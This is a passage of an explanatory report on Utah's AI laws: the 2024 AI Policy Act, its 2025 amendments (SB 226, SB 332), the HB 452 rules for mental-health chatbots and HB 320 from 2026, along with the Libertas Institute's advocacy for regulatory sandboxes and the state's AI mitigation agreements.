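# The Libertas Institute and Utah's 2025 Changes to Its AI Law

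## What was Utah's AI law before 2025, and what is the Libertas Institute?

In March 2025 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed three bills on artificial intelligence. SB 226 narrowed the duty to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, SB 332 delayed the expiry of part of the state's existing AI law, and HB 452 set rules for mental-health chatbots (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). The first two bills amended the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 (the 2024 act), and the third grew out of research by an office created under that act.

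The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, had spent years campaigning for regulatory sandboxes, programs that let a company test a product under supervision while the state waives or relaxes some of its rules. The 2024 act contains something similar.

### The 2024 act

Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, both Republicans, sponsored the act as SB 149. The final votes were 26 to 0 in the Senate and 73 to 0 in the House, according to the bill history, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Cox signed it on March 13, 2024, and it took effect on May 1. Cullimore told a House committee that government should have "a light touch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act put few demands on the technology itself and dealt mostly with how businesses use it.

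The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) defined generative AI broadly in its enrolled text, the final version that both chambers passed. The term covered any artificial system that is trained on data, interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication, and produces unscripted output similar to a human's with limited or no human oversight.

The law's first rule was that a business accused of violating a consumer-protection statute could not defend itself by saying that generative AI had made the unlawful statement, committed the unlawful act or contributed to the violation. The rule applied to every statute administered by the Division of Consumer Protection, the state's consumer-law enforcer. *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of Utah Legislature briefing slides from February 2024, describes a firm that hires an AI consultancy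 to generate advertisements in real time. The system produces a prohibited likeness of a famous person, and the consultancy cannot use the AI's role as a defense. A separate section applied the same idea to criminal law, so that a person who committed an offense with the aid of generative AI, or intentionally prompted it to commit one, could be guilty of that offense.

The act then set a disclosure duty for ordinary businesses. Anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in dealings covered by the division's statutes had to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the person was talking to an AI, but only "if asked or prompted by the person". In the slides' example, the outdoor retailer REI texts someone a financing offer, and the customer cannot tell whether a human wrote it. REI doesn't have to disclose that it is using AI unless the customer asks, in which case the AI must answer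 honestly.

People in regulated occupations, meaning jobs for which the Department of Commerce requires a license or state certification, had to disclose the AI prominently without being asked. They had to do so verbally at the start of a spoken exchange and by electronic message before a written one. In the slides' example, a licensed mental-health company that launches an AI tool to engage potential clients at a public school must disclose the AI even if no student asks. Anyone who offered a regulated service through generative AI also had to meet the requirements of the occupation, so a business could not use AI to get around licensing.

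The briefing slides describe the duty to disclose AI use without being asked as applying to "sensitive interactions", but the law as enacted tied that duty to the provider's license, regardless of how sensitive the exchange was. SB 226 added a sensitivity test in 2025.

Utah's 2024 act required most businesses to identify a chatbot as AI only "if asked or prompted", while regulated occupations had to disclose their use of AI without being asked. IAPP reported this distinction correctly at the time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Enacts Consumer Disclosure Requirements for Businesses Using Bots and Generative AI* (2024) pointed to Senate committee materials that tie the chatbot duty to a direct question from the consumer. Some press accounts wrongly say that every chatbot had to identify itself up front. *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, a summary on the University of Utah's privacy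 site, makes the opposite mistake by saying that regulated occupations had to disclose only "when prompted".

The Division of Consumer Protection enforced the law. Its director could impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. The division could also go to court, where a judge could issue an injunction, impose a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation, and order the business to pay the people injured any money it had received through the violation. If the division won, the business also owed the division's attorney fees, court costs, and investigation costs. The $5,000 penalty mentioned in some summaries applied only to someone who violated an administrative or court order.

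The act also included a sunset clause, which repeals a law on a set date unless the legislature acts. The clause applied only to the chapter that covered the AI office and its programs, which is called the "Artificial Intelligence Policy Act", the same name as the whole bill. That chapter was due to expire on May 1, 2025, exactly a year after the act took effect. The disclosure duties and the no-defense rule were elsewhere in the code and had no end date, so if lawmakers had done nothing in 2025, Utah would have lost its AI office but kept its disclosure rules. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), the enrolled text of SB 332, moved the chapter's repeal date to July 1, 2027.

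### The AI office and its agreements

The 2024 slides include the line "We can't regulate what we don't understand", and the legislature addressed that problem in the chapter with the sunset provision. The chapter created the Office of AI Policy inside the Department of Commerce and required it to run a "learning laboratory", a research and consultation program. The office opened on July 8, 2024, according to TechBuzz News (2024). Its first head was Zachary Boyd of Brigham Young University, as KSL reported in *'Trust in technology'*. Boyd had spoken for the bill at its House hearing.

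Under the 2024 text the process ran roughly as follows.

1. The office set a learning agenda, a list of AI policy questions it meant to study. The first was AI and mental health.
2. It invited companies to take part or accepted their applications, and weighed how useful each company's technology and expertise would be to the agenda.
3. A company that got in signed a participation agreement with the office and the relevant state agencies. It had to keep records, report as agreed, and tell the office immediately of any incident that led to consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data.
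4. A participant that wanted relief from state rules applied for a regulatory mitigation agreement. It had to show that it had the technical skill and the money to run the test responsibly, that consumers might benefit enough to outweigh the risks, that it had a plan to monitor and minimize those risks, and that the test was suitably limited in scale and duration.
5. The agreement itself fixed the number and types of users, any geographic limits, the safeguards and the relief.
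6. It could last no more than 12 months. The company could ask for a single 12-month extension, at least 30 days before the first term ended, and the office had to decide before that term ran out.
7. Each year, before November 30, the office reported its findings to a legislative committee, together with any laws it recommended.

On the face of the text, a company got less from a mitigation agreement than the word "exemption" suggests. The definition of mitigation listed terms on when the company might have to repay users, a period to fix a problem before penalties applied, reduced civil fines, and "other terms" fitted to the technology. Margaret Busse, who headed the Department of Commerce, similarly told lawmakers that if a product deceived a customer during the test, the developer could work with regulators toward a reduced penalty and make the customer whole. An agreement could also waive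 requirements outright, since participants remained subject to every requirement that it did not "expressly" waive or modify, and the slides mention limited exemptions from law. By June 2025, the program's leaders emphasized exemptions. Cox and Busse (2025), in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, call the agreements "temporary, tailored exemptions from existing state laws" in return for oversight.

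The office could remove a participant at any time and for any reason. Participation did not count as state approval, and the state accepted no liability for what went wrong.

ElizaChat, a company that uses AI to support teenagers' mental health, was an early participant. Its chief executive, Dave Barney, had spoken for the bill in committee in both chambers. Cox and Busse present the company as choosing to work with regulators rather than bypass them, which is probably fair, though they are describing their own program.

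The office opened in July 2024 and its chapter was originally due to lapse in May 2025, so any agreement that ran the full 12 months would have outlived the law that authorized it. The current code, which appears under the title of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) but includes amendments from 2026, allows two extensions instead of one. Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that the office was still letting companies test products under tailored oversight in September 2026.

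### The Libertas Institute and the sandbox

Libertas is a non-profit think tank that advocates free markets, property rights, personal freedom and limited government. It publishes positions on dozens of Utah bills each year and scores legislators on their votes. Outside Utah, it is best known for promoting regulatory sandboxes.

Rees Empey, the institute's senior director of state government affairs, explained how a regulatory sandbox works to a Kansas Senate committee on March 10, 2025. His example was a founder who wants to sell drone insurance without the standard six-month premium, since a hobbyist may fly only a couple of times a year (Empey, 2025). The founder applies to the sandbox and names the rules that stand in the way. If the application is accepted, the state temporarily waives those rules and the founder sells to real customers, typically for two years or more, while reporting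 customer numbers and problems. The people running the sandbox then use the results to recommend that agencies or the legislature keep, change or repeal the rules. They can expel a company that acts in bad faith, and customers can still sue for harm.

Libertas traces its interest in regulatory sandboxes to a Utah business called Otmo. Alex Carter founded it in 2017 to offer car owners a cooperative alternative to extended warranties, and closed it after regulators sent a cease-and-desist order. The Libertas Institute's *Groundbreaking Regulatory Sandbox Law Scaling Across the Country* says the institute "developed an innovative new policy" in response. That overstates the novelty, because Utah broadened an existing idea. The Platte Institute's *Research Note* credits the concept to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which started its program in 2016. Arizona had a working sandbox for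 financial technology (fintech) in 2018, which the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2023) describes as the first successful one in the United States.

Utah expanded its regulatory sandboxes in stages, according to the Libertas Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Your State*. The state created a fintech sandbox in 2019 (HB 378) and an insurance sandbox in 2020 (HB 402). The Utah Supreme Court also launched a sandbox for legal services in 2020. In 2021, HB 217 created a general sandbox open to every industry, and a 2022 bill merged the fintech and insurance programs into it.

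Libertas says it helped create all four. The evidence is strongest for the all-industry program. The State Policy Network, an alliance of like-minded think tanks, describes it as the product of a Libertas campaign that was planned to take three years but took two because the pandemic made officials eager for recovery measures. Atlas Network's *Libertas Institute's regulatory sandbox project named a finalist* also credits the institute with securing the reform. Both groups are allies of Libertas and were considering it for awards, so their praise deserves some skepticism, but they agree on the basic facts. For insurance, Libertas wrote in 2020 that it had been urging legislators and regulators to adopt sandboxes. For the legal-services program, the only evidence is the institute's own claim, and the court ran that program itself through an office described in the State Justice Institute's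 *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Project*.

Critics of HB 217 feared it would weaken consumer protection. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that analyzed the bill before it passed, thought the bill's safeguards were adequate.

Libertas then promoted the model in other states, which is Empey's job. It claims to have helped more than a dozen states pass sandbox laws. In March 2025, Empey counted four states with all-industry sandboxes (Arizona, Kentucky, Missouri and Utah) and eleven with sandboxes for particular industries. By Empey's figures, those fifteen states had drawn only about forty participants in total, and many of the programs were still getting started. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate Lessons from State Regulatory Sandboxes* ranks Utah's as the most active, with most of its participants in legal services, the program in which Libertas's role is least well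 documented.

### Did Libertas have a hand in the 2024 act?

The all-industry sandbox and the AI office's program are separate, though both are called sandboxes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* now advertises a supervised "AI Sandbox", and Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* quotes the office's director on the "sandbox authority" the legislature gave it. HB 217 created the all-industry sandbox, which belongs to the Utah Office of Regulatory Relief and takes businesses of any kind for up to two years. The AI program came three years later, under a different law and office, and paired regulatory relief with a research agenda.

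Utah's 2024 AI program resembles a regulatory sandbox. ALEC (2024), a national group that writes model bills for state legislators, called the mitigation agreements "similar to regulatory sandboxes", and a lawyer whom IAPP interviewed compared the laboratory to Utah's 2019 fintech program. Years of sandbox advocacy probably made the 2024 design feel familiar to Utah lawmakers.

That is an inference about climate, however, and no documented role for Libertas in SB 149 has turned up. ALEC credits Cullimore and Moss. Cox and Busse describe collaboration with leaders from industry, academia and government but don't name the institute. The bill's supporters before the Utah Legislature's *Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) included the Salt Lake Chamber, the hospital system Intermountain Health and several technology executives. The minutes of the Utah Legislature's *House Economic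 Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024) list no Libertas speaker either. The institute's director of government affairs was at the Capitol the day that House committee met, February 20, but testified for a bill on military members' occupational licenses, according to the Utah Legislature's *House Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024).

The Libertas Institute's published positions also give no sign that it played a part in SB 149. Its *Libertas Legislation Tracker* for the 2024 session backed two bills to strengthen the all-industry sandbox, HB 91 and HB 282. The tracker also covered topics as narrow as cold-plunge tubs and eyelash technicians, but it did not list SB 149. *The 2024 Libertas Legislator Index* (2024) did not score the vote on the bill either. These omissions do not rule out an informal role, since private conversations would not appear in either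 publication.

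## How did SB 226 and SB 332 change the disclosure duty and the life of the law?

Effective May 7, 2025, SB 226 replaced the section of the 2024 act that held the disclosure duties with a new chapter of the consumer code, Title 13, Chapter 75. Businesses must still disclose their use of AI when a customer asks, and some licensed professionals must still disclose it without being asked, but both duties are narrower than before. SB 332 only changed a repeal date.

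Cullimore, who had sponsored the 2024 act, sponsored both bills. Sollitt (2025) reported in *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback 'onerous' AI regulation for these businesses* that Cullimore told a committee hearing in February 2025 that his earlier law was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses that handle no sensitive information, such as salons and barber shops. The 2024 act treated a barber's chatbot much like a doctor's because Utah also licenses barbers and cosmetologists.

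### The 2024 and 2025 wording

The right-hand column below follows the enrolled text of SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). In consumer law, a "supplier" is a business that offers or carries out consumer transactions.

| | 2024 act | SB 226 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as generative AI | A system that interacts with a person by text, audio or visual communication | A system "designed to simulate human conversation" with a consumer by those means |
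| Who must answer when asked | Anyone using it in dealings covered by any statute the division enforces | A supplier, in a consumer transaction |
| What triggers the answer | The person asks or prompts | The person makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether it is a human or AI |
| How to answer | "Clearly and conspicuously" | No standard given |
| Regulated occupations | Disclose at the start, whatever the subject | Disclose at the start only if the interaction is high-risk |
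| Safe harbor | None | Available if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout |
| Maximum fines | $2,500 per violation; $5,000 per violation of an order | The same |

The new definition leaves out AI that only sends messages. Davis Polk, a law firm, concludes in *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) that AI-written appointment confirmations and reminders now fall outside the law. The law would probably still cover a reminder system that can also chat with the customer.

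An interaction is high-risk if it meets any one of three tests:

- The AI collects sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data.
- It gives personalized recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. Financial, legal, medical and mental-health advice or services are the listed examples.
- The division has added the application by rule.

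The enrolled text joins the first two tests with "or", so a clinic's intake bot that records symptoms and gives no advice is high-risk because it collects health data. Gluck and Davis Polk both join the tests with "and", which would make the category much smaller and exclude the bot.

The high-risk duty binds only people who provide services in a regulated occupation. Summaries often miss this. Sollitt describes the high-risk category by subject (finance, law, medicine, mental health) without mentioning licenses. AGORA's *Utah SB 226 (Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments 2025)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, runs suppliers and regulated professionals together. But if an unlicensed company offers a budgeting app that gives personalized financial advice, the interaction is high-risk and the company still only has to answer honestly when a user asks. (Mental-health chatbots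 have their own rules under HB 452.)

Legal advice is on the high-risk list, but on a plain reading the up-front duty doesn't cover lawyers, because a regulated occupation has to be one that the Department of Commerce regulates, and the state Supreme Court regulates Utah's lawyers. The Utah law firm Kirton McConkie, writing in Chambers' *Utah's AI Governance Model* (2026), nevertheless gives law as an example of a regulated occupation.

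The safe harbor blocks enforcement of the disclosure section if the AI clearly and conspicuously identifies itself at the outset and throughout. It can call itself generative AI, an AI assistant or simply not human. A business needs both the opening notice and the continuing notice, though Gluck's summary treats them as alternatives. The division, in consultation with the Office of AI Policy, may make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify. Kirton McConkie suggests a persistent visual indicator or notices within the chat, and doubts that a line in the terms of service would be enough. The firm also advises businesses to treat the safe harbor as their default so they don't have to work out whether a given exchange is high-risk.

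Labeling the AI protects a business from little else. If the AI misleads a customer about a price, the business is still liable under ordinary consumer law, however well the AI is labeled. SB 226 also kept the 2024 rule that using AI is no defense.

SB 226 also made any breach of the new chapter a violation of Utah's general ban on deceptive practices by suppliers, which the 2024 act did not do. Davis Polk reads the law as giving consumers no right to sue. A plaintiff might still try to sue under that ban, because the chapter leaves every other legal remedy in place.

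The 2024 act's criminal provision on offenses committed with generative AI took its definition of that term from the section that SB 226 repealed, and SB 226 did not amend the provision to match.

### Three drafts in ten days

The original bill, which the Utah Legislature printed on February 4, 2025, already contained the safe harbor, the clear-request rule and the high-risk test for regulated occupations. It defined generative AI as a system designed to simulate human "communication". It also had a fourth high-risk trigger, under which financial, legal, medical and mental-health advice or services counted as high-risk on their own, whether or not they were personalized.

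Cullimore's first substitute, dated February 11, made small edits. It changed "communication" to "conversation", the word that supports Davis Polk's point about reminders. It also slightly broadened the question that triggers disclosure, so a customer could ask about "artificial intelligence" without specifying generative AI.

The second substitute, dated February 14, changed more. It merged the professional-advice trigger into the one for personalized advice and dropped "clearly and conspicuously" from the supplier's duty. It also gave the Office of AI Policy its consulting role on the rules and added the new repeal date for the office's chapter. The Business and Labor Committee recommended this version the same day by a vote of 5–0, with three members absent (Utah State Senate, 2025). LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that the enrolled bill differs from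 the second substitute only in naming Moss as House sponsor.

Combining the two triggers matters most for routine professional work. In the first two drafts, an AI that provided any financial service for an accountant was high-risk. In the final text, financial services are an example of personalized advice or information that people might rely on for a big decision. It is arguable whether a listed service still counts automatically, because the word "including" before the list leaves open whether each item must also meet the general test.

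### A shop, an accountant and a clinic

Suppose a clothing shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about sizes and returns. Under the 2024 act, the bot had to identify itself as AI only if the customer asked or prompted it. SB 226 keeps that rule but requires the question to be clear. "Am I talking to a real person?" should qualify, while "hello, is anyone there?" probably doesn't. If the bot carries an AI label throughout the conversation, the safe harbor protects the shop even if the bot fails to answer a direct question properly.

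An accountant who prepares personal tax returns uses a bot to book appointments. Accountancy is a regulated occupation, so in 2024 the cautious course was to disclose the AI before the first message, though it was debatable whether booking an appointment counted as providing accounting services. Under SB 226, a bot that takes only a name and a time is not high-risk, and the accountant has the same duty as the shop. If the bot also asks for last year's income to prepare for the meeting, it is collecting financial data, and disclosure is due before the chat starts if the intake is part of the accountant's service. An accountant who doesn't want to track which questions the bot asks can use the safe harbor and label the bot as AI throughout the chat.

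A clinic whose bot asks about symptoms and suggests what to do had to disclose the use of AI up front in 2024 and still does, because the bot collects health data and gives personal medical advice. The notice must be spoken at the start of a call and written before a text chat. A clinic that does this prominently complies without the safe harbor. Keeping the notice up throughout the conversation adds protection if someone later argues that the first one wasn't prominent enough.

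The 2024 act put the up-front duty on a "person" who provides regulated services, a word that in legal drafting usually includes companies. SB 226 instead puts it on an "individual". It is unclear who that individual is when a clinic's bot gives advice with no clinician involved, so a careful clinic would assume that the duty applies. It is also unclear whether the safe harbor covers the requirement to follow the rules of the occupation when providing services through AI. Read literally, it does, because that requirement is in the same section as the disclosure duties. Licensing authorities could still act under their own laws, which the chapter does not displace.

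### SB 332 and the repeal date

SB 332 only postpones the expiration of the AI office's chapter to July 1, 2027. The 2024 act had set the expiration for May 1, 2025, and both SB 332 and SB 226 strike out that date. Some accounts give the old date as May 7, 2025, but that was the day the two bills would take effect by default.

An extension that started on May 7 would have come six days after the chapter lapsed. Both bills therefore let the new expiration date apply as soon as the governor signed, provided that two-thirds of the members elected to each chamber had voted for the bill. AGORA dates the enactment of SB 226 to March 27. Lawmakers amended the chapter in 2026.

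After its second substitute, SB 226 made the same change as SB 332, so either bill alone would have kept the office open.

### Which rules expire in 2027?

Only one of Utah's three AI chapters expires in July 2027, although it is common to read that all of the state's AI rules do. Chapter 72, which the 2024 bill numbered Chapter 70, contains the Office of AI Policy, its research program and its power to sign agreements with companies. Chapter 72a contains the rules for mental-health chatbots, and Chapter 75 contains the disclosure duties, the safe harbor and the no-defense rule.

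The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), the code section that lists repeal dates for Title 13, has two entries, Chapter 72 and an unrelated employment law. Utah keeps a separate list of laws that a committee must review before they lapse. The Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) draws on both lists to show everything due for repeal between April 2027 and April 2028. It includes Chapter 72 but not Chapters 72a or 75.

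The staff put Chapter 72 among the provisions that lapse without a committee review, so it will end on July 1, 2027 unless lawmakers act in the 2027 General Session. The disclosure duties would survive, but Chapter 75 would still rely on Chapter 72 for its definition of "artificial intelligence technology" and require the division to consult an office that no longer existed.

### HB 320 and the office's agreements

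In 2026 the legislature rewrote much of Chapter 72 through HB 320, sponsored by Representative Paul Cutler in the House and Cullimore in the Senate. The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker records votes of 69 to 0 in the House and 28 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor's signature on March 18. The changes took effect on May 6, but the repeal date did not change.

The enrolled text from the Utah Legislature (2026) redefines the regulatory mitigation agreement. The 2024 definition referred to repayments, reduced fines and time to fix problems. Under the new one, an agreement lets a company use its AI "despite a law or rule" that might hinder that use, which is much closer to the exemption that Cox and Busse had described in 2025. HB 320 allows a second extension, so an agreement can now run for up to three years.

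HB 320 also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and the relevant authority tell a company how an existing law applies to its technology. This could help a company that is unsure whether it needs relief. Courts, public schools, state-funded colleges and local governments can now be parties to both kinds of agreement alongside state agencies, so a company can seek relief from a city's rules as well as the state's.

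The office must now audit participants regularly, and each agreement must set out any disclosures that consumers must receive. But HB 320 repealed the section that required participants to keep records and report harmful incidents immediately. Although the office can still impose such duties through its rules or the agreements, the statute no longer guarantees them, which is a real loss in a program that tests AI on patients.

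### What the program had produced by autumn 2026

The best-described agreement outside mental health is with Doctronic, a company whose AI reviews requests to renew prescriptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) sets out the terms. For one year, the state does not enforce professional licensing rules against the company, so its AI can decide whether to renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription, and health-privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

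The foundation, a think tank that supports the program, also notes that each waiver takes a lot of paperwork and benefits a single company, which raises a risk of favoritism. It proposes using the early data to set performance benchmarks and then giving the same relief to any company that meets them.

Banta reported in September that the office was also studying where the state might need more regulation. On October 5 the state announced a larger set of health projects. Two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, and several companies agreed to test AI tools and report the results to the office, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy, and involve outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI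 push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Outside evaluation is welcome because the office has an obvious interest in its program looking good. These reports show that the number of tests is growing, but not yet that the tools are safe or that patients get care sooner.

Enforcement of the disclosure rules is harder to trace. Kirton McConkie's guide from May 2026 names no case, but it is compliance advice and might not list any. The state does not seem to have planned for much enforcement. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025) on SB 226 as introduced estimated the cost to the state at $12,000 a year and listed the income from fines as unknown.

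No bill to extend or replace Chapter 72 had become public by early December 2026, although lawmakers may be drafting one. A separate 2026 bill on frontier AI, the most capable models, died in the state Senate after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and will be in the Senate when Chapter 72 expires. Unless the legislature acts first, any of the October health agreements that runs for a full 12 months will outlast the chapter that authorizes it by about three months.

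## What does HB 452 require of mental-health chatbots?

HB 452 grew out of the Office of AI Policy's first research project, on AI and mental health. Since May 7, 2025, it has limited how suppliers of therapy-like chatbots may use users' data and advertising, and has required the chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It also gives companies that adopt clinical safeguards a defense if the state accuses them of practicing therapy without a license. Moss sponsored the bill in the House and Cullimore in the Senate.

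### The review behind the bill

The office started the project in July 2024 and presented its proposals to legislators on October 16. The slides, Boyd's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), describe conversations with hundreds of people, including therapists, insurers, hospital systems, academics and state health officials. The main problem was that nobody could say how Utah regulated an AI whose work resembled a licensed clinician's, so companies had no clear way to comply. Some therapists avoided AI for similar reasons, while others used it in dangerous ways.

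About 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). That figure is a share of therapists rather than clients, so it doesn't show how often chatbots harm people.

Boyd and Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, later wrote about the review in a commentary for the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the SCI Institute's summary, *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, clinicians tended to stress harm and professional risk, while people who had lived with mental illness often stressed access and empowerment. Academics worried about bias and long-term effects. Everyday users were enthusiastic but uneasy about becoming emotionally dependent on the tools. The office also sought out people in care facilities and the parents of affected children. According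 to Boyd, they described their interests very differently from caregivers. Boyd ran the office, so this is an insider's account.

The office made three proposals:

- Consumer protections would cover data, advertising, disclosure and algorithms that put engagement ahead of users' well-being.
- Therapists could use AI if they protected privacy, obtained informed consent and remained responsible for care.
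- Developers of "higher level" tools, meaning those that do work normally reserved for licensed humans, would owe their customers a duty of care. In return for safeguards such as human oversight and a third-party audit, they would get a safe harbor from unlicensed-practice laws and some negligence claims.

HB 452 enacted much of the first proposal and a narrower version of the third. The Utah Office of AI Policy addressed the second through guidance, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025). The bill left out the express duty of care and made the outside audit optional.

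### Agreements with ElizaChat and Legion Health

In December 2024, before the bill was published, the office announced its first regulatory mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers. A chat about stress or friendships could turn into mental-health therapy, which requires a license. If that happens, the agreement gives the company 30 days to fix the problem, according to the announcement in TechBuzz News (2024). ElizaChat must also connect the affected users with licensed therapists and refer severe cases to trusted adults. Consumer-protection law still applies in full.

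*ElizaChat*, a page from the Utah Office of AI Policy, describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent and regular reports to the office. The page includes no results.

A second mental-health agreement, signed in mid-March 2026, lets Legion Health's AI renew a limited set of psychiatric prescriptions. The AI may not diagnose patients or start treatment, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). In the first phase, a physician reviews every refill before it reaches a pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI can send refills directly only after the company meets agreed benchmarks. It may not renew prescriptions for controlled substances, and patients can still sue for malpractice.

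HB 452, by contrast, offers a standing route that any supplier can take without negotiating its own agreement with the office.

### Which products fall under the law?

A mental-health chatbot has to meet both parts of a definition in the Utah Legislature's enrolled text:

1. It uses generative AI to hold interactive conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist.
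2. Its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can or will provide therapy or help a user "manage or treat mental health conditions".

The text excludes technology that only provides scripted output, such as guided meditations, or only analyzes what a person writes in order to connect them with a human therapist.

An app that invites people to work through their anxiety with an AI therapist plainly meets both parts. A disclaimer that the app "is not therapy" wouldn't necessarily change that, because a reasonable user might still believe it could help with a condition. Wellness apps are harder to classify, because an app that promises better relationships and a calmer mood may have nothing to do with a mental-health *condition*. The state's filing page, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot*, paraphrases the second part to include technology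 designed to "otherwise improve a user's mental health". That wording would cover most wellness bots, but the statute is narrower and takes precedence over the page.

The greatest doubt is whether the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Someone who confides in one after a bereavement may well be having a therapy-like conversation, and so many people now use assistants this way that believing they help is not obviously unreasonable. The text doesn't specify whether to judge the whole product or the single conversation. Boyd's slides listed OpenAI among the companies in the field, but the Utah Office of AI Policy told legislators that startups offering "general mental health support" were not its primary concern. The commentary also defends the safe harbor partly by arguing that, without safer specialized tools, people might turn to riskier general-purpose chatbots. This argument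 makes most sense if the law doesn't cover those chatbots. A general assistant probably falls outside the law unless its supplier promotes it for mental health, but a court could disagree.

A referral tool that asks fixed questions and then lists nearby therapists is outside the law because it produces no unscripted output and so doesn't use generative AI. A referral tool that does use generative AI can rely on the second exclusion as long as it only matches people with therapists. If it also gives coping advice to people on the waiting list, it loses the exclusion.

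### Data, advertising and disclosure

A supplier may not sell to, or share with, any third party a Utah user's health information or anything the user tells the chatbot. A "Utah user" is anyone who is in the state when they use it. There are three exceptions for health information:

- A health-care provider requests it and the user consents.
- The user asks the supplier to give it to their health plan.
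- A contractor needs it to keep the chatbot working. Both companies must then follow federal health-privacy rules as if the supplier were a health-care provider bound by them.

The ban covers both health information and "user input", but the exceptions apply only to health information. Suppose a user types that their sister is moving out on Saturday, and the app sends the message to another company's language model to generate a reply. If the message isn't health information, no exception applies, and the law would seem to forbid an ordinary technical step. A supplier's best argument is that anything a person tells a mental-health chatbot relates to their mental health. The definition of health information is broad enough to support this, since it covers any information relating to an individual's health or condition. Despite the term "individually identifiable", the information doesn't have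 to identify anyone, so removing names may not be enough to let a supplier sell chat data.

Under HB 452, a chatbot may advertise a specific product in conversation only if it clearly marks the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier may not use what the user has said to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. For example, a chatbot may show every user a labeled advertisement for a sleep aid, but may not show it only to users who mention insomnia. The supplier may, however, use what the user has said to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, such as a paid version.

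The chatbot may also recommend a therapist, even a specific one. Read literally, that permission overrides the whole advertising section, so it is unclear whether a chatbot must disclose that the therapist paid for the referral.

The chatbot must clearly and conspicuously disclose that it is AI and not a human at three points:

- before the user can reach its features
- at the start of an interaction, if the user has been away for more than seven days
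- whenever the user asks or otherwise prompts it about whether AI is in use

Someone who opens the app every day might see the notice only once unless they ask. The rule is still stricter than SB 226's general one, because the first notice is automatic and the later question doesn't have to be "clear and unambiguous".

The Division of Consumer Protection enforces these duties with the same maximum fines and court remedies as under the 2024 act.

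None of the mandatory duties concerns the quality of the chatbot's advice. A supplier can comply with all of them without testing the product or planning for a suicidal user. Two of the office's proposed consumer protections, putting well-being ahead of engagement and explaining the product's limitations, became conditions of the optional defense rather than duties.

### The affirmative defense

HB 452 put the defense in the code on professional licensing, separately from the consumer rules. It applies when the state accuses a supplier of unlawful conduct, which includes practicing a licensed profession without a license, or of unprofessional conduct. As with any affirmative defense, the accused has to prove it. The supplier must show that it:

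1. created, maintained and implemented a written policy that meets the statute's requirements
2. kept documents on the underlying AI models, the training data, compliance with federal health-privacy rules, the handling of user data, and its efforts to keep the product accurate, reliable, fair and safe
3. filed the policy with the Division of Professional Licensing
4. complied with every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation

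The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe fifteen procedures. Under these procedures, licensed therapists take part in development and review, development and monitoring follow clinical best practice, and the supplier regularly reviews safety, accuracy and efficacy. The supplier must also identify foreseeable harms and take steps to prevent them, let users report bad interactions, and have a protocol for responding in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm. The other procedures cover matters such as instructions for safe use, discrimination, privacy, and putting users' mental health ahead of engagement or profit.

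The most demanding procedure is testing. Before release and regularly afterwards, the supplier must test the chatbot to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist poses to a patient. The statute doesn't specify how to measure either risk. Risk varies among therapists and patients, and a company would need to decide whether to count only disasters such as suicide or also smaller harms such as bad advice. The standard also compares users with people in therapy, though many users would otherwise get no care. A chatbot could leave them better off while still being riskier than a good therapist.

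It is also unclear whether a supplier has to achieve that level of safety or only run a reasonable program of tests aimed at it. The word "ensure" favors the stricter reading. But the statute formally requires the supplier to have a policy that describes the procedure and to follow that policy, which leaves room for the looser reading.

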